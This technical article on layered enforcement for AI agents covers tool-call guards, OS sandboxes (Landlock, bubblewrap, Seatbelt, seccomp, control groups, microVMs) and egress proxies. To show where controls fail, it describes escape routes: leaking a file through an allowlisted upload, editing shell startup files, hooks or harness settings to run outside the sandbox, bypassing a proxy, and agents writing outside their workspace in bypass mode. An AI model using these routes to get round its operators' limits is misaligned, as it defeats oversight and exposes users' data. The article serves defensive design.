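# Layered policy enforcement for AI agents: files, network, compute and external API calls

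## What an agent's policy layers have to control

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, so its output causes actions. It edits files, runs programs and sends requests to internet services, often with little supervision. A policy for such an agent is an explicit set of rules about which actions are allowed. The people who run the agent write these rules separately from their instructions to the model, and a component other than the model must enforce them. Enforcement is layered when several such components work in different places, such as the operating system, the network exit and the service that provides the agent's tools.

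### From text to action

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) presents the agent's loop as an algorithm. The paper covers OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its user's own machine, and similar agents, but the algorithm also fits coding agents.

The loop starts with an event, such as a message from the user or a scheduled trigger. The harness, which is the ordinary program around the model, combines the request with the session history, stored memory and descriptions of the available tools into a list of messages. It sends this list to the model and appends the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, the harness parses it, runs the function and appends the result. It then sends the longer list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the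 task is complete or the harness reaches its maximum number of steps. For example, if the user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet, the model first calls a weather service and then, with the forecast in the list, calls another tool that writes the file.

The model produces only text. Brooker emphasizes in *Agent Safety is a Box* that running the model changes nothing in the world and that an agent acts only through its tools. The earliest a check can stop an action is therefore just before dispatch, when the harness has received the proposed call but has not yet carried it out. A check placed there is called a guard.

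The effects of a tool call depend on the tool. A calendar tool may send a single request to a single service. A shell tool takes a command line, and the harness starts a process to execute it, which can start further processes. A process reaches files and the network through system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, lists the system calls behind an upload with the command-line program curl: `openat` and `read` for the file, then `connect` and `sendto` for the network. A single tool call can therefore start a process, read a file and send data over the network, using processor time and memory as it does so.

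Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP tool call is a message to a server containing a tool's name and arguments. Since the July 2026 specification, each message is self-contained, so the server doesn't have to keep a session (Google, *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates*).

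### Why the model's judgement is not enough

The model chooses each tool call based on everything in the message list, which combines the operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of any web page a tool fetched into one sequence. Prompt injection occurs when the model treats text in material the agent reads as an instruction. A sentence in a README file can be enough. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used OpenClaw-type agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. These agents keep their standing instructions in text files, often with advice on resisting injection. Such advice is a weak remedy because it works only through the model, so later text in the context can override it.

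An agent can also do damage without an attacker. The model may misread the task, pick the wrong file, or write a command whose effects go further than the user wanted. Its behaviour is hard to predict, because the same skill (a written description of how to do a job) can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context. Sistla and colleagues list both prompt injection and misalignment, a mismatch between what the model pursues and what its users want, as reasons why agents leak data or run malicious programs.

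A policy does not have to tell these causes apart. *Tether* assumes an adversary who knows the full policy and can make the agent issue any terminal command. Only the monitor and its rules are beyond the adversary's control. This assumption is harsh for everyday use, but it also covers honest mistakes, because the adversary could make the agent issue any command that a confused model might issue.

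Some harnesses add a second language model that reviews each command before it runs. This reviewer can judge the intent behind a command, which a fixed rule cannot. Sistla and colleagues object that it can't support a formal guarantee, because its verdicts are probabilistic and it is itself open to prompt injection. Brooker, an engineer who works on agent policy at Amazon Web Services, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that people want agents because they find ways to a goal that nobody planned for, and that this flexibility makes it hard to prove anything about what the model will attempt. In his example, a rule outside the agent caps each refund at the purchase price and allows one refund per order, so the operator can work out the largest possible loss without knowing what the model has read. The calculation holds only if every refund goes through the point where the rule is enforced.

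### The concepts behind a policy layer

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including some who could write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor for this, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of authorized kinds of access. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough for analysis and tests to establish that it works correctly.

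Anderson gives the Honeywell 635 as an example of a system that fails these requirements. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but for input and output the program called the supervisor, most of which ran with that check switched off. The supervisor and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Nearly all the code on that machine was part of what security engineers now call the trusted computing base, all the code that must work correctly for the policy to hold.

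Pirch and colleagues extend the comparison to agents, with the model as the untrusted user, the harness as the kernel, and tools as system calls. The four agents they examined do poorly by this standard because each enforces its file access rules at the same privilege level at which it processes input. A fault in handling hostile input could therefore compromise the check itself.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) presents eight design principles drawn from experience. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery. Under this principle, designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the results of earlier checks. Least privilege means every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the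 damage from an accident or error. For an agent that makes honest mistakes, least privilege is probably the more useful of the two.

Complete mediation can still let a program make a harmful write. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with what Hardy calls a nearly true story. A timesharing company had a compiler that let users name a file for debugging output. The compiler also had a licence to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. When a user gave it the name of the billing file in that directory, the operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed it to overwrite the billing records. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, its licence and its user, with no way to state which one it was using for which file.

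In this case, the check ran and gave the answer that the rules prescribed. A confused deputy is a program induced to use its authority by someone who lacks that authority. An agent fits this description closely because it holds its user's permissions and acts on text from strangers. Its tools can be confused deputies too. Brooker concedes in a footnote that restricting an agent to certain tools works only if nobody can use those tools to cause unexpected side effects.

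*A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) also separates two components in networks whose routers reserve bandwidth. The policy decision point decides whether a request may proceed, and the policy enforcement point obtains that decision and accepts or denies the request accordingly. The two can run on the same machine or on separate ones. The enforcement point must obtain a decision even when a request arrives with no policy information, so omitting that information doesn't bypass the policy. NIST, the US standards institute, still defines the two components in a similar way.

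The distinction matters for agents because it is easy to put a good decision point in the wrong place. A guard may return the correct decision on every tool call and still protect very little if a process already running can perform the forbidden action through the operating system.

### One task, six channels

Sistla and colleagues use a small example that contains most of the difficulty. An agent works in a repository where one file, `data/servers.csv`, holds a company's inventory. The user wants the agent to read this file for local checks, but the agent must not send the inventory out. It may also upload a harmless status report, `scratch/report.txt`, to `api.github.com`.

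The agent now uploads the report file, copies the inventory over it, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but a correct policy has to permit the first and refuse the second.

These commands pass through several channels, each with its own question for a policy to answer.

| Channel | Question for the policy | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | May the agent call this tool with these arguments? | Three calls to a shell tool, two of them identical |
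| Process | Which programs may run, with what privileges, and what may they start? | The shell starts curl and the copy program |
| Files | Which paths may a process read, write or delete? | The agent reads both files and overwrites the report |
| Network | Which hosts may a process reach, and through what exit? | Both uploads go to `api.github.com` |
| Compute | How much processor time and memory may the task use, and how many processes? | All three commands need very little |
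| External service | What may the request do at the service, and with whose authority? | GitHub receives two uploads |

Suppose the operator writes a rule only for files. The task requires the agent to read the inventory and to read and write the report, so the rule permits these operations. The copy complies with the rule, and so does each upload, because the only file operation in an upload is another read of the report.

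A rule for network destinations is also not enough by itself. The operator has put `api.github.com` on the allowlist, the list of hosts the agent is allowed to connect to, and the first and last commands both connect to it. A guard on tool calls that checks only the command receives the same string both times, so it cannot allow one and block the other. Rules about processes and compute help even less, since both programs are ordinary ones that the task needs and neither runs for long. An operator could write all of these rules, each sensible for its channel, and the inventory would still be sent out without breaking any of them. The user prohibited sending particular content to a destination, but the file rule covers only paths and the network rule only hosts.

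Stricter rules on a single channel would stop the leak, but they would also block work the user asked for. The agent cannot run the local checks if it cannot read the inventory, and it cannot send the status report if it has no access to GitHub.

Other gaps arise because an agent can produce the same effect through more than one channel. If the operator removes the agent's upload tool but leaves it a shell, the agent can make the same request from a script, and the command that starts the script need not mention the network. Sistla and colleagues distrust checks on a command's text because a Python script or a shell pipeline can perform file and network operations that are difficult to predict before it runs.

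Restricting only the sandbox also leaves gaps. A sandbox is an execution environment that runs code under limits on files, network and compute, which the operator enforces from outside that code. It can block all of a process's network access without affecting a mail tool that the harness runs elsewhere. Whether a rule protects anything depends on what the other channels leave open, so an operator cannot judge one layer without a list of the others.

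Most designs combine layers. Brooker's depends on network controls that block every route except the one where his policy applies, and the *Tether* monitor depends on the kernel and a network proxy working correctly. Proposals differ on which layer should guarantee enforcement. Pirch and colleagues would contain an untrustworthy model with established operating system security techniques, such as isolation and privilege separation. Brooker would enforce policy at a gateway, a service outside the sandbox that provides the agent's tools and authorizes each call to them. Sistla and colleagues argue that rules must take account of what the agent has already done, because an upload that was harmless earlier may leak inventory data once the agent has read it.

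## Enforcing limits in the operating system: files, processes and compute

Every program, whether a compiler or a script the model just wrote, needs a system call to open a file or connect to a server. A rule that the kernel applies at that point works even if nobody can tell from the command's text what the program will do.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* mainly argues for enforcing limits in the operating system. The company's AI Red Team, which studies attacks on AI systems, published it in January 2026. Coding agents run arbitrary code by design, since an agent that repairs a failing test has to write code and execute it. Once a subprocess runs that code, a guard in the harness can't see or control what it does. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to reach a restricted one. Limits in the operating system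 cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, in the mode that bypasses their usual approvals. Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the workspace, even through a symbolic link, but the file tools of the other two did not refuse. A shell command reached the same path under all three agents. Gemini CLI's check worked correctly, but it was part of the file tool, which the shell command did not use.

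Kernel limits also reduce how often a user has to approve an action. NVIDIA's red team observes that developers who must approve every action get used to it and start approving without reading. If the sandbox confines a command to harmless files, the harness can run it without approval.

### Mandatory and recommended controls

The red team considers three controls mandatory: blocking network connections except to known-good destinations, blocking file writes outside the agent's workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are.

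The second control exists because some files outside the workspace run automatically. A shell executes `~/.zshrc` whenever it starts, so a line the agent adds there will later run with the user's full permissions. The third control addresses the same risk inside the workspace. Many harnesses read settings from the project directory, including hooks (shell commands that run on certain events) and the commands that start local MCP servers. These commands often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit the settings could run its own command without the sandbox's limits. The red team therefore rules out approval prompts for these files and accepts only changes that the user makes by hand.

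The danger is realistic. *Ring-0 by Default* found that each of the three agents could write to its own settings file in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could also do so in its edits mode. The test did not establish whether the programs then adopted the changes.

It is hard to say which files count as configuration, though. Docker lists Git hooks, build files such as `Makefile` and the scripts in `package.json` among the files that execute implicitly during normal development. An operator can protect the hooks and the harness's settings, but an agent fixing a build has to edit the build files. The only safeguard left is then for someone to review the changes before running them.

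The recommended controls go further:

- blocking reads outside the workspace;
- putting the whole development environment into the sandbox, including hooks and MCP start-up scripts;
- giving the sandbox its own kernel through virtualization;
- asking for a fresh approval each time an action would break the isolation rules;
- keeping secrets out of the agent's hands;
- limiting the sandbox's lifetime, so that code and secrets do not pile up in it.

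The red team only recommends restricting reads, perhaps because a secret does little damage while it cannot leave the machine. Protection then depends mostly on the network rule, which is not enough in the inventory example from the previous section because the task needs access to GitHub.

### Three ways to restrict paths

Landlock is a Linux kernel security module, available since version 5.13, that lets any program restrict itself without administrator rights. The procedure that *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes has four steps.

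1. The program creates a ruleset and names the kinds of access it will govern, such as reading files, writing files and creating directories. Landlock will deny every kind on this list unless a rule allows it.
2. The program adds rules. For each one it opens a directory, for example `/usr`, and states which kinds of access it allows to everything below.
3. The program sets a flag called `no_new_privs`. From then on, neither it nor its children can gain privileges by starting a program that normally runs with higher ones.
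4. The program applies the ruleset to itself and starts the agent's command.

The kernel now checks each file access by that process, and every child process inherits the restrictions. A process cannot remove them. It can add as many as 16 layers of rules, and an access succeeds only if every layer and the ordinary file permissions allow it.

The list in the first step needs care, because anything missing from it stays allowed, and older kernels support fewer kinds of access. Before the third version of its interface, for instance, Landlock could not deny truncation, so a process with no right to write a file could still empty it. (What a sandbox should do when the kernel has no Landlock at all is a matter for a later section.)

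Within a Landlock layer, a single rule anywhere along the path is enough to grant access. Once an operator makes the workspace writable, no other Landlock rule can exclude `.git/hooks`. To protect configuration files with Landlock alone, an operator has to grant write access to the workspace's subdirectories one by one and leave out the protected ones.

Bubblewrap, a small command-line tool for Linux, handles this case more easily because it changes what the process can see. It uses a mount namespace, which is a separate view of the directory tree for one group of processes. The new view starts completely empty. Bubblewrap then adds the host directories that its arguments name, and according to Arch Linux's *bwrap*, a manual page, it does so in the order given. A later entry can therefore cover part of an earlier one:

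```
--ro-bind /usr /usr
--bind    /work/repo /work/repo
--ro-bind /work/repo/.git/hooks /work/repo/.git/hooks
```

The first line makes the system's programs visible but read-only. The second makes the repository writable, and the third puts a read-only view of the hooks on top. The user's SSH keys are not in the list, so they do not exist for processes in the sandbox. Further options give the sandbox its own list of processes and a network with no outside connection.

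Bubblewrap's maintainers stress that it is a tool for building sandboxes and has no security policy of its own. The level of protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to it. If an operator mounts a powerful system service's socket in the sandbox, a process inside may be able to use that service to run commands outside the sandbox.

Seatbelt is the equivalent built into macOS. A launcher starts the program under a profile, a list of rules that allow or deny operations such as reading files, writing files or starting processes. The kernel checks each operation against these rules, and child processes inherit them. Unlike Landlock, Seatbelt can deny access to a directory inside an allowed one.

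*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) uses a strict kernel profile to confine coding agents that an attacker may already control. The profile denies everything by default, allowing the agent only to read the system libraries and one private key, execute its own program, and connect to one local socket. The agent cannot directly access even its own workspace. Instead, it sends requests through the socket to a host mediator, a component outside the sandbox that carries out all approved reads and writes. This is slower than direct access, but the mediator can check and record each read of a sensitive file.

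### Default rules in Claude Code and OpenShell

Most users keep the rules that come with a product, so the defaults matter. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* documents a sandbox for the shell commands that Claude Code runs. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes, with separate layers for the network, files, processes and calls to the model. *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* gives its defaults.

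| | Claude Code's shell sandbox | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The whole computer, except certain denied directories | `/usr`, `/lib`, `/etc`, `/var/log` and the writable directories |
| Writable | The working directory and everything below it | `/sandbox` and `/tmp` |
| File mechanism | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Landlock |
| Applies to | Shell commands and their child processes | The agent itself and its child processes |

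Claude Code and OpenShell have similar limits on writing files but very different limits on reading them. Under Claude Code's default, a command can read the user's SSH keys and cloud credentials. Anthropic notes this and advises users to deny access to those directories. Users can also deny access to the whole home directory and then allow the current project again, which comes close to OpenShell's default. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes finer settings, in which the rule for the more specific path takes precedence and a ban on all `.env` files still applies inside an otherwise readable home directory.

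The difference probably comes from where the sandboxes run. Claude Code's shell commands run on the developer's own machine, where compilers and package managers read settings from many places, and denying access by default would break some of them. An OpenShell sandbox usually has a container's filesystem, which holds few personal files.

The sandboxes also differ in what they cover. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules in the harness, so two mechanisms control access to the same files. Claude Code merges the paths from both sets of rules into the sandbox's configuration, which keeps the shell consistent with the permission rules but doesn't put the file tools under the kernel's control. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may also propose rerunning it outside. This requires the user's approval by default,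 and an administrator can disable the option. OpenShell runs the agent itself inside the sandbox, and its file rules stay fixed until the operator creates a new sandbox.

Neither default would prevent the inventory leak, since both let the agent read and write freely in its workspace.

### The guarantee as a formal statement

Claims about sandboxes are often vague. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, state theirs precisely. They train agents to work in a command line, which means executing a great many commands that no one has reviewed. Let P be the process that runs a command together with all its descendants, W the task's working directory, R a fixed set of read-only system paths, and T a time limit. The sandbox guarantees four things:

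| Guarantee | In words | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| writes(P) ⊆ W | P writes only inside the working directory | Landlock |
| reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R | P reads only there and in the system paths | Landlock |
| net(P) = ∅ | P has no network connections | A separate, unconnected network namespace |
| wall(P) ≤ T | P ends within the time limit | A watchdog process outside the sandbox |

The Landlock ruleset follows the first two lines almost exactly. It grants the rights to read files, list directories and execute programs on each path in R, and the same rights plus those to write, create and remove on each path in W. The watchdog kills the whole session when the time limit expires (ten seconds in the experiments), so a background job cannot keep running after the command that started it has ended.

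Because P includes all descendants, the statement does not depend on which programs the command starts. However, it covers only commands that pass a preliminary filter, which rejects text patterns typical of recursive deletion and of fork bombs, programs that copy themselves until the machine cannot start any more processes. Su and Wen need this filter because the four lines prevent neither problem. A command that deletes everything in W still writes only inside W, and nothing in the statement limits memory or the number of processes. The filter checks the command's text, so it has the weaknesses of all such checks. These weaknesses matter little in training, where each workspace is disposable, but they matter more when the workspace holds a developer's only copy of a project.

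An agent that needs even one outside service needs an exception to the third line, usually through a proxy.

### Processes: fewer privileges and fewer system calls

File rules work only if the process they restrict cannot change or bypass them. A process with administrator rights might mount another filesystem or attach itself to a program outside the sandbox. Sandboxes limit these actions.

To drop privileges, the launcher, which may need to be root to set up the sandbox, switches to an ordinary user before it starts the agent's program. NVIDIA lists `sandbox` as OpenShell's default user, and the launcher verifies that the switch succeeded. According to NVIDIA's newer *Policy Schema Reference*, however, the container platform selects the user if the policy doesn't specify one, and Docker and Podman use the one set in the container image. OpenShell rejects a policy that explicitly specifies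 root, so it is better for operators to specify a user than to rely on the default.

The second way is seccomp, a Linux feature for filtering system calls. A process gives the kernel a small filter program, which the kernel runs on every later system call by that process and its children. The filter receives the call's number and arguments and returns a decision, such as allowing the call or refusing it with an error. It cannot follow pointers into the program's memory, and file paths are passed as pointers, so a filter can forbid all mounting but not the opening of one particular file. This is why sandboxes combine seccomp with Landlock or a mount namespace.

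OpenShell's seccomp filter blocks system calls that mount filesystems, enter or create certain namespaces, inspect another process's memory, load programs into the kernel or install further seccomp filters. Operators cannot change the list of blocked calls. Because the filter blocks only the calls on that list, a system call added in a future kernel would presumably stay available until NVIDIA adds it to the list.

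OpenShell applies these restrictions in seven steps:

1. The supervisor, the program that launches and oversees the sandbox, runs privileged helpers that create the network namespace.
2. The supervisor sets `no_new_privs` and applies a first, narrow seccomp filter to all its own threads. It blocks mounting and the loading of kernel modules, among other things.
3. The new child process enters the network namespace.
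4. The child drops its privileges, first the groups and then the user.
5. The child turns off core dumps, which are copies of a program's memory that the system saves after a crash.
6. The child applies the Landlock rules.
7. The child applies the full seccomp filter.

The order matters because several steps remove something that an earlier step needs. NVIDIA gives two reasons. Setting up the network namespace requires privileged helpers, so it must happen before the process drops privileges. Dropping privileges requires `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/group`, so it must happen before Landlock restricts access to those files. The list of blocked calls implies a third reason. The full filter blocks `setns`, which the child uses to enter the network namespace, so step 7 must come after step 3. The first filter allows `setns` for the same reason.

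The agent's program must also start last, because Landlock and seccomp normally bind only the process that applies them and the children it starts afterwards. If the program ran earlier, any child it started in the meantime could keep access that the later steps were supposed to remove. The first filter limits what an attacker could do by taking over the supervisor, which runs as long as the sandbox does and keeps more privileges than the agent.

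### Compute: memory, processor time and duration

A process can obey all of these rules and still make the machine unusable. On Linux the main remedy is control groups. The kernel puts a set of processes into a group, adds up what they use together, and enforces limits that the operator writes into a few files. A group for a modest coding task might have these values:

```
memory.max   2147483648
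cpu.max      200000 100000
pids.max     256
```

The first line limits the whole group to 2 GiB of memory. If the group reaches the limit and the kernel cannot free enough memory, it kills a process in the group. The second line allows the group 200,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000-microsecond period, the equivalent of two processors running constantly. When the group uses up its share, the kernel pauses it until the next period. The third line limits the group to 256 processes and threads at once, so a fork bomb cannot grow past that number.

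None of these values ends a task, so the harness also needs a wall-clock timeout, after which it kills every process in the group. With a timeout of 600 seconds, the task can use at most 2 × 600 = 1,200 seconds of processor time, whatever the agent runs. This assumes that the agent can't write to the control files, so the compute limits depend on the file rules.

Unix also has older limits that apply to each process separately. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, runs its agents under bubblewrap and gives each process a maximum file size and a limit on processor time equal to the task's time budget. Such limits are simple and need no special rights, but the count of processor time starts at zero for every child process. With a limit of 600 seconds, 256 processes could use 153,600 seconds in total if nothing else stopped them. A sleeping process uses almost no processor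 time, so only a wall-clock timeout will end it.

The available limits also depend on the operating system. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes an agent system for scientific work whose harness tests each sandbox before use by attempting a write and a connection. On macOS, the sandbox profile limited writes and network access, and the system could enforce a time limit but had no cap on memory or the number of processes.

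All of these limits measure resource use on the local machine. An agent can send a request that rents a hundred servers from a cloud provider, or has a paid model work for an hour, while using only a few milliseconds of processor time and very little memory locally. The control group registers nothing unusual. A limit on spending therefore has to come from a component that can interpret the request, such as a gateway.

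### Sandlock: fixed rules and run-time decisions

Some sensible rules depend on facts that are known only once the program is running. For example, an operator may want to allow network access while a package installs and withdraw it when the tests begin. A ruleset fixed for the whole run cannot express this.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox that splits enforcement between the kernel and a supervisor outside the sandbox. Sandlock turns rules that can be decided before the program starts, such as which directories it may read or which system calls are forbidden, into Landlock rules or seccomp filters that the kernel enforces alone. When a decision depends on a run-time value, such as the address of a connection, the kernel suspends the system call and notifies the supervisor, which decides whether to allow it. Sandlock refuses any operation that neither can safely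 decide.

A known danger of leaving decisions to a supervisor is that another thread can change a call's arguments after the supervisor approves them. The supervisor reads the arguments from the program's memory, and the kernel reads them again to carry out the call. Salaün mentions such race conditions as a reason not to enforce limits on kernel resources from an ordinary process. For network connections, Sandlock's supervisor copies the arguments, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself. Sandlock leaves rules about file paths to Landlock, which does not have this problem.

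The supervisor can also tighten the policy during a run, for example by cutting off the network when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng caution that a program's name is only a signal, since hostile code can use another name. The protection comes from the limits the supervisor then imposes.

Sandlock can also connect several commands by pipes and give each its own restrictions. In the inventory example, one stage could read the inventory and run the checks without network access, while another could reach GitHub but not open the inventory. This would block the copying trick, because the stage that uploads the report could not read the file. But the sandbox does not control what travels through the pipe, as Wang and Zheng acknowledge, so the first stage could pass the inventory along as part of its "report". The operator also has to find a workable way to divide the task.

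Wang and Zheng measured the costs on one workstation with a six-core processor:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | about 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Redis database, write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Small network exchange, median | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

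The database test covered only Sandlock's default fixed rules, which the kernel applies with little extra work. The third row shows the overhead of run-time decisions, because the supervisor handled every message in that test. An extra 35 microseconds is negligible for an agent whose model calls take between 0.1 and 10 seconds, but it could matter for programs that exchange many small messages.

The evidence on security is thinner. The paper reports ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted directories or exceeding the memory limit, and all ten gave the result the policy required. They show that the rules take effect in ordinary cases, but no one was trying to break out. The first author works at the company that publishes Sandlock, so an outside test would be valuable.

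Sandlock avoids control groups because they can require rights that developers lack. Its supervisor counts new processes, adds up the memory that programs request, and slows a process by repeatedly stopping and resuming it. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for code that accidentally uses too many resources, but they regard control groups as stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust them.

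### The shared kernel, and virtual machines

Everything so far depends on the kernel working correctly. A container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel separates from the rest using namespaces, control groups and seccomp. It uses the same kernel as the host, as do bubblewrap, OpenShell's Landlock rules and Sandlock. The kernel is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and it is far larger than the small, verifiable mechanism that Anderson asked for. Sandboxed code that exploits a kernel flaw could get past every layer at once. Filtering system calls reduces how much kernel code a process can reach, but some always remains reachable.

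The usual solution is a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. NVIDIA's red team recommends virtual machines. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not meant to withstand kernel flaws, and they call a small virtual machine, or microVM, the right choice when hostile code from several customers shares one machine.

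Docker builds its sandboxes for agents this way. Each sandbox has its own kernel and shares no memory or processes with the host. The agent may have administrator rights inside the sandbox, which lets it install packages without weakening the boundary with the host.

A second kernel adds start-up time. Wang and Zheng's comparison of existing tools lists about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, which runs microVMs; 200 for gVisor, which puts a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the sandbox and the host; and 30 for bubblewrap. These are reference values, not results of their own tests. An agent may run dozens of commands a minute. At 30 a minute, starting a new Firecracker machine for each command would add three seconds, compared with less than a fifth of a second with Sandlock. An operator can avoid most of this delay by keeping one machine for the whole session, as Docker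 does, but whatever earlier commands leave behind then remains available to later ones. This is the accumulation that the red team wants to limit. Virtual machines also need hardware support, a system image that someone maintains, and memory for the second kernel.

A separate kernel does not protect files shared between the host and the virtual machine. In Docker's direct mode, the agent edits the user's own working directory, and any hook or build script it changes will run on the host when the user next commits or builds. Docker warns that changes to Git hooks do not appear in `git diff`. Its alternative gives the agent a private copy of the repository and mounts the original read-only, so the agent's changes reach the user's files only when the user brings them over. Local MCP servers also weaken the isolation, because they run on the host with the host's permissions and an agent inside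 the virtual machine can still call their tools.

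## Enforcing limits on the network: one exit through a proxy

Su and Wen could cut off the network completely because their training tasks need no connections. Most working agents have to download packages, push code or call a service, so the operator has to let some traffic out of the sandbox and block the rest. Operators usually do this with an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that all of the sandbox's outgoing traffic must pass through.

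### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, argues that file limits and network limits each fail without the other. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

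In the inventory example, if the operator limits only files, a script can read the inventory, as the task requires, and send the contents to any server on the internet. If the operator limits only the network, allowing only `api.github.com`, the agent can add a command to `~/.zshrc` or the harness's settings that later runs outside the sandbox, where the network rule does not apply.

Network rules also depend on files. OpenShell's proxy identifies programs by their paths, and programs use files on disk to determine which certificates to trust and how to look up host names. NVIDIA warns that an agent with write access to system directories could tamper with all three. Keeping `/usr` and `/etc` read-only therefore also protects the network rules.

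With both limits in place, the agent can still send the inventory to GitHub, but nowhere else. Anthropic's post says that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated", which is too strong for any task that needs an outside service. The post also reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but that measures convenience. Anthropic's later guide to secure deployment is more careful and warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the allowlist.

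### Proxy settings and network namespaces

The simplest way to send traffic to a proxy is to put its address in two environment variables, `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`. Environment variables are named settings that a process passes to the programs it starts. Programs such as curl, pip, npm and git read these two variables and connect to the proxy instead of the destination.

The kernel does not enforce this convention, so each program, or a library it uses, has to read and follow the variables. Even a harmless script can bypass the proxy. According to Anthropic's guide, the `fetch()` function in Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, ignores both variables by default and connects directly. Newer versions have a setting that makes `fetch()` follow them, but a hostile script can always open its own connection.

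A network namespace removes this choice. It gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, addresses and routes, separate from those of the host. A new namespace has no link to the outside, so OpenShell adds one, a pair of virtual interfaces that work like the two ends of a cable. Its proxy listens at the host's end. A process that ignores the proxy variables can still try to connect elsewhere, but it gets an error because it can reach only the proxy. The limit therefore doesn't depend on programs using the variables.

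A process must not be able to add another route from inside, so OpenShell withholds the privilege needed to change its network settings. OpenShell's seccomp filter also blocks entry into other namespaces and restricts the kinds of socket a process may open. It allows ordinary internet sockets, which programs need to reach the proxy, and blocks sockets for Bluetooth, raw network packets and communication between virtual machines and their host.

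Other sandboxes apply the same principle in different ways. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox runs shell commands in a separate namespace and connects them to the proxy through a Unix socket, a channel between processes on the same machine. On macOS, a Seatbelt profile blocks connections that skip the proxy. A Docker container can run with no network and a single mounted socket. In a cloud data centre, an operator can put the agent on a private network with no internet connection and a firewall that allows traffic only to the proxy.

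### One request through OpenShell

Suppose the agent runs curl to upload its status report to `api.github.com`. The request passes through OpenShell in seven steps:

1. curl connects to the proxy and asks it to open a tunnel to `api.github.com` on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.
2. The proxy identifies the calling program. It gets the path of the program file from the kernel, so it does not have to rely on a name that the program supplies. It also looks at the programs that started this one and, for interpreters such as Python, at the command line. The first time it sees a program, it computes a hash of the file, a short value that serves as a fingerprint. If the hash later changes, the proxy refuses the connection.
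3. The proxy consults Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine that acts as the decision point. An entry in the policy must match the host, the port and the program. If none does, the proxy refuses the connection and OpenShell shows the request to the operator, who can approve the destination.
4. The proxy resolves the host name, which means that it looks up the corresponding network address in the Domain Name System (DNS). It refuses to connect if the result is a forbidden internal address.
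5. The proxy examines the first bytes that curl sends through the tunnel. If they begin an encrypted connection, the proxy decrypts the traffic.
6. If the policy has rules for individual requests to this host, the proxy applies them.
7. The proxy forwards the request to GitHub, adding the real access token if OpenShell manages one for the agent.

Matching on the calling program limits which programs in the sandbox can reach a destination. An operator can let the package manager reach the package registry and curl reach GitHub, while blocking a program the agent has just compiled from both. But the match checks only which program opens the connection, so the agent can still run curl, directly or from a script, and choose what it sends.

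The hash can be used to detect a change to a file after its first use, but not whether the file was already bad. Path patterns can also let bad programs through. NVIDIA warns against `/**`, which matches every program, and suggests narrower patterns such as `/sandbox/.vscode-server/**`. But `/sandbox` is writable by default, so even this pattern would presumably match a program that the agent put there itself.

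The check for internal addresses has to come after the lookup because whoever controls a domain chooses its address and can point it at a machine inside the operator's own network. That machine might be a database, or the metadata service that many cloud providers offer at `169.254.169.254`, which can issue credentials to programs on the same server. OpenShell always refuses the range containing this address, as well as the addresses a machine uses to reach itself. It can allow a connection to a private address on a company network if the operator has written the exact host name into the policy, but a wildcard rule also needs an explicit list of permitted addresses.

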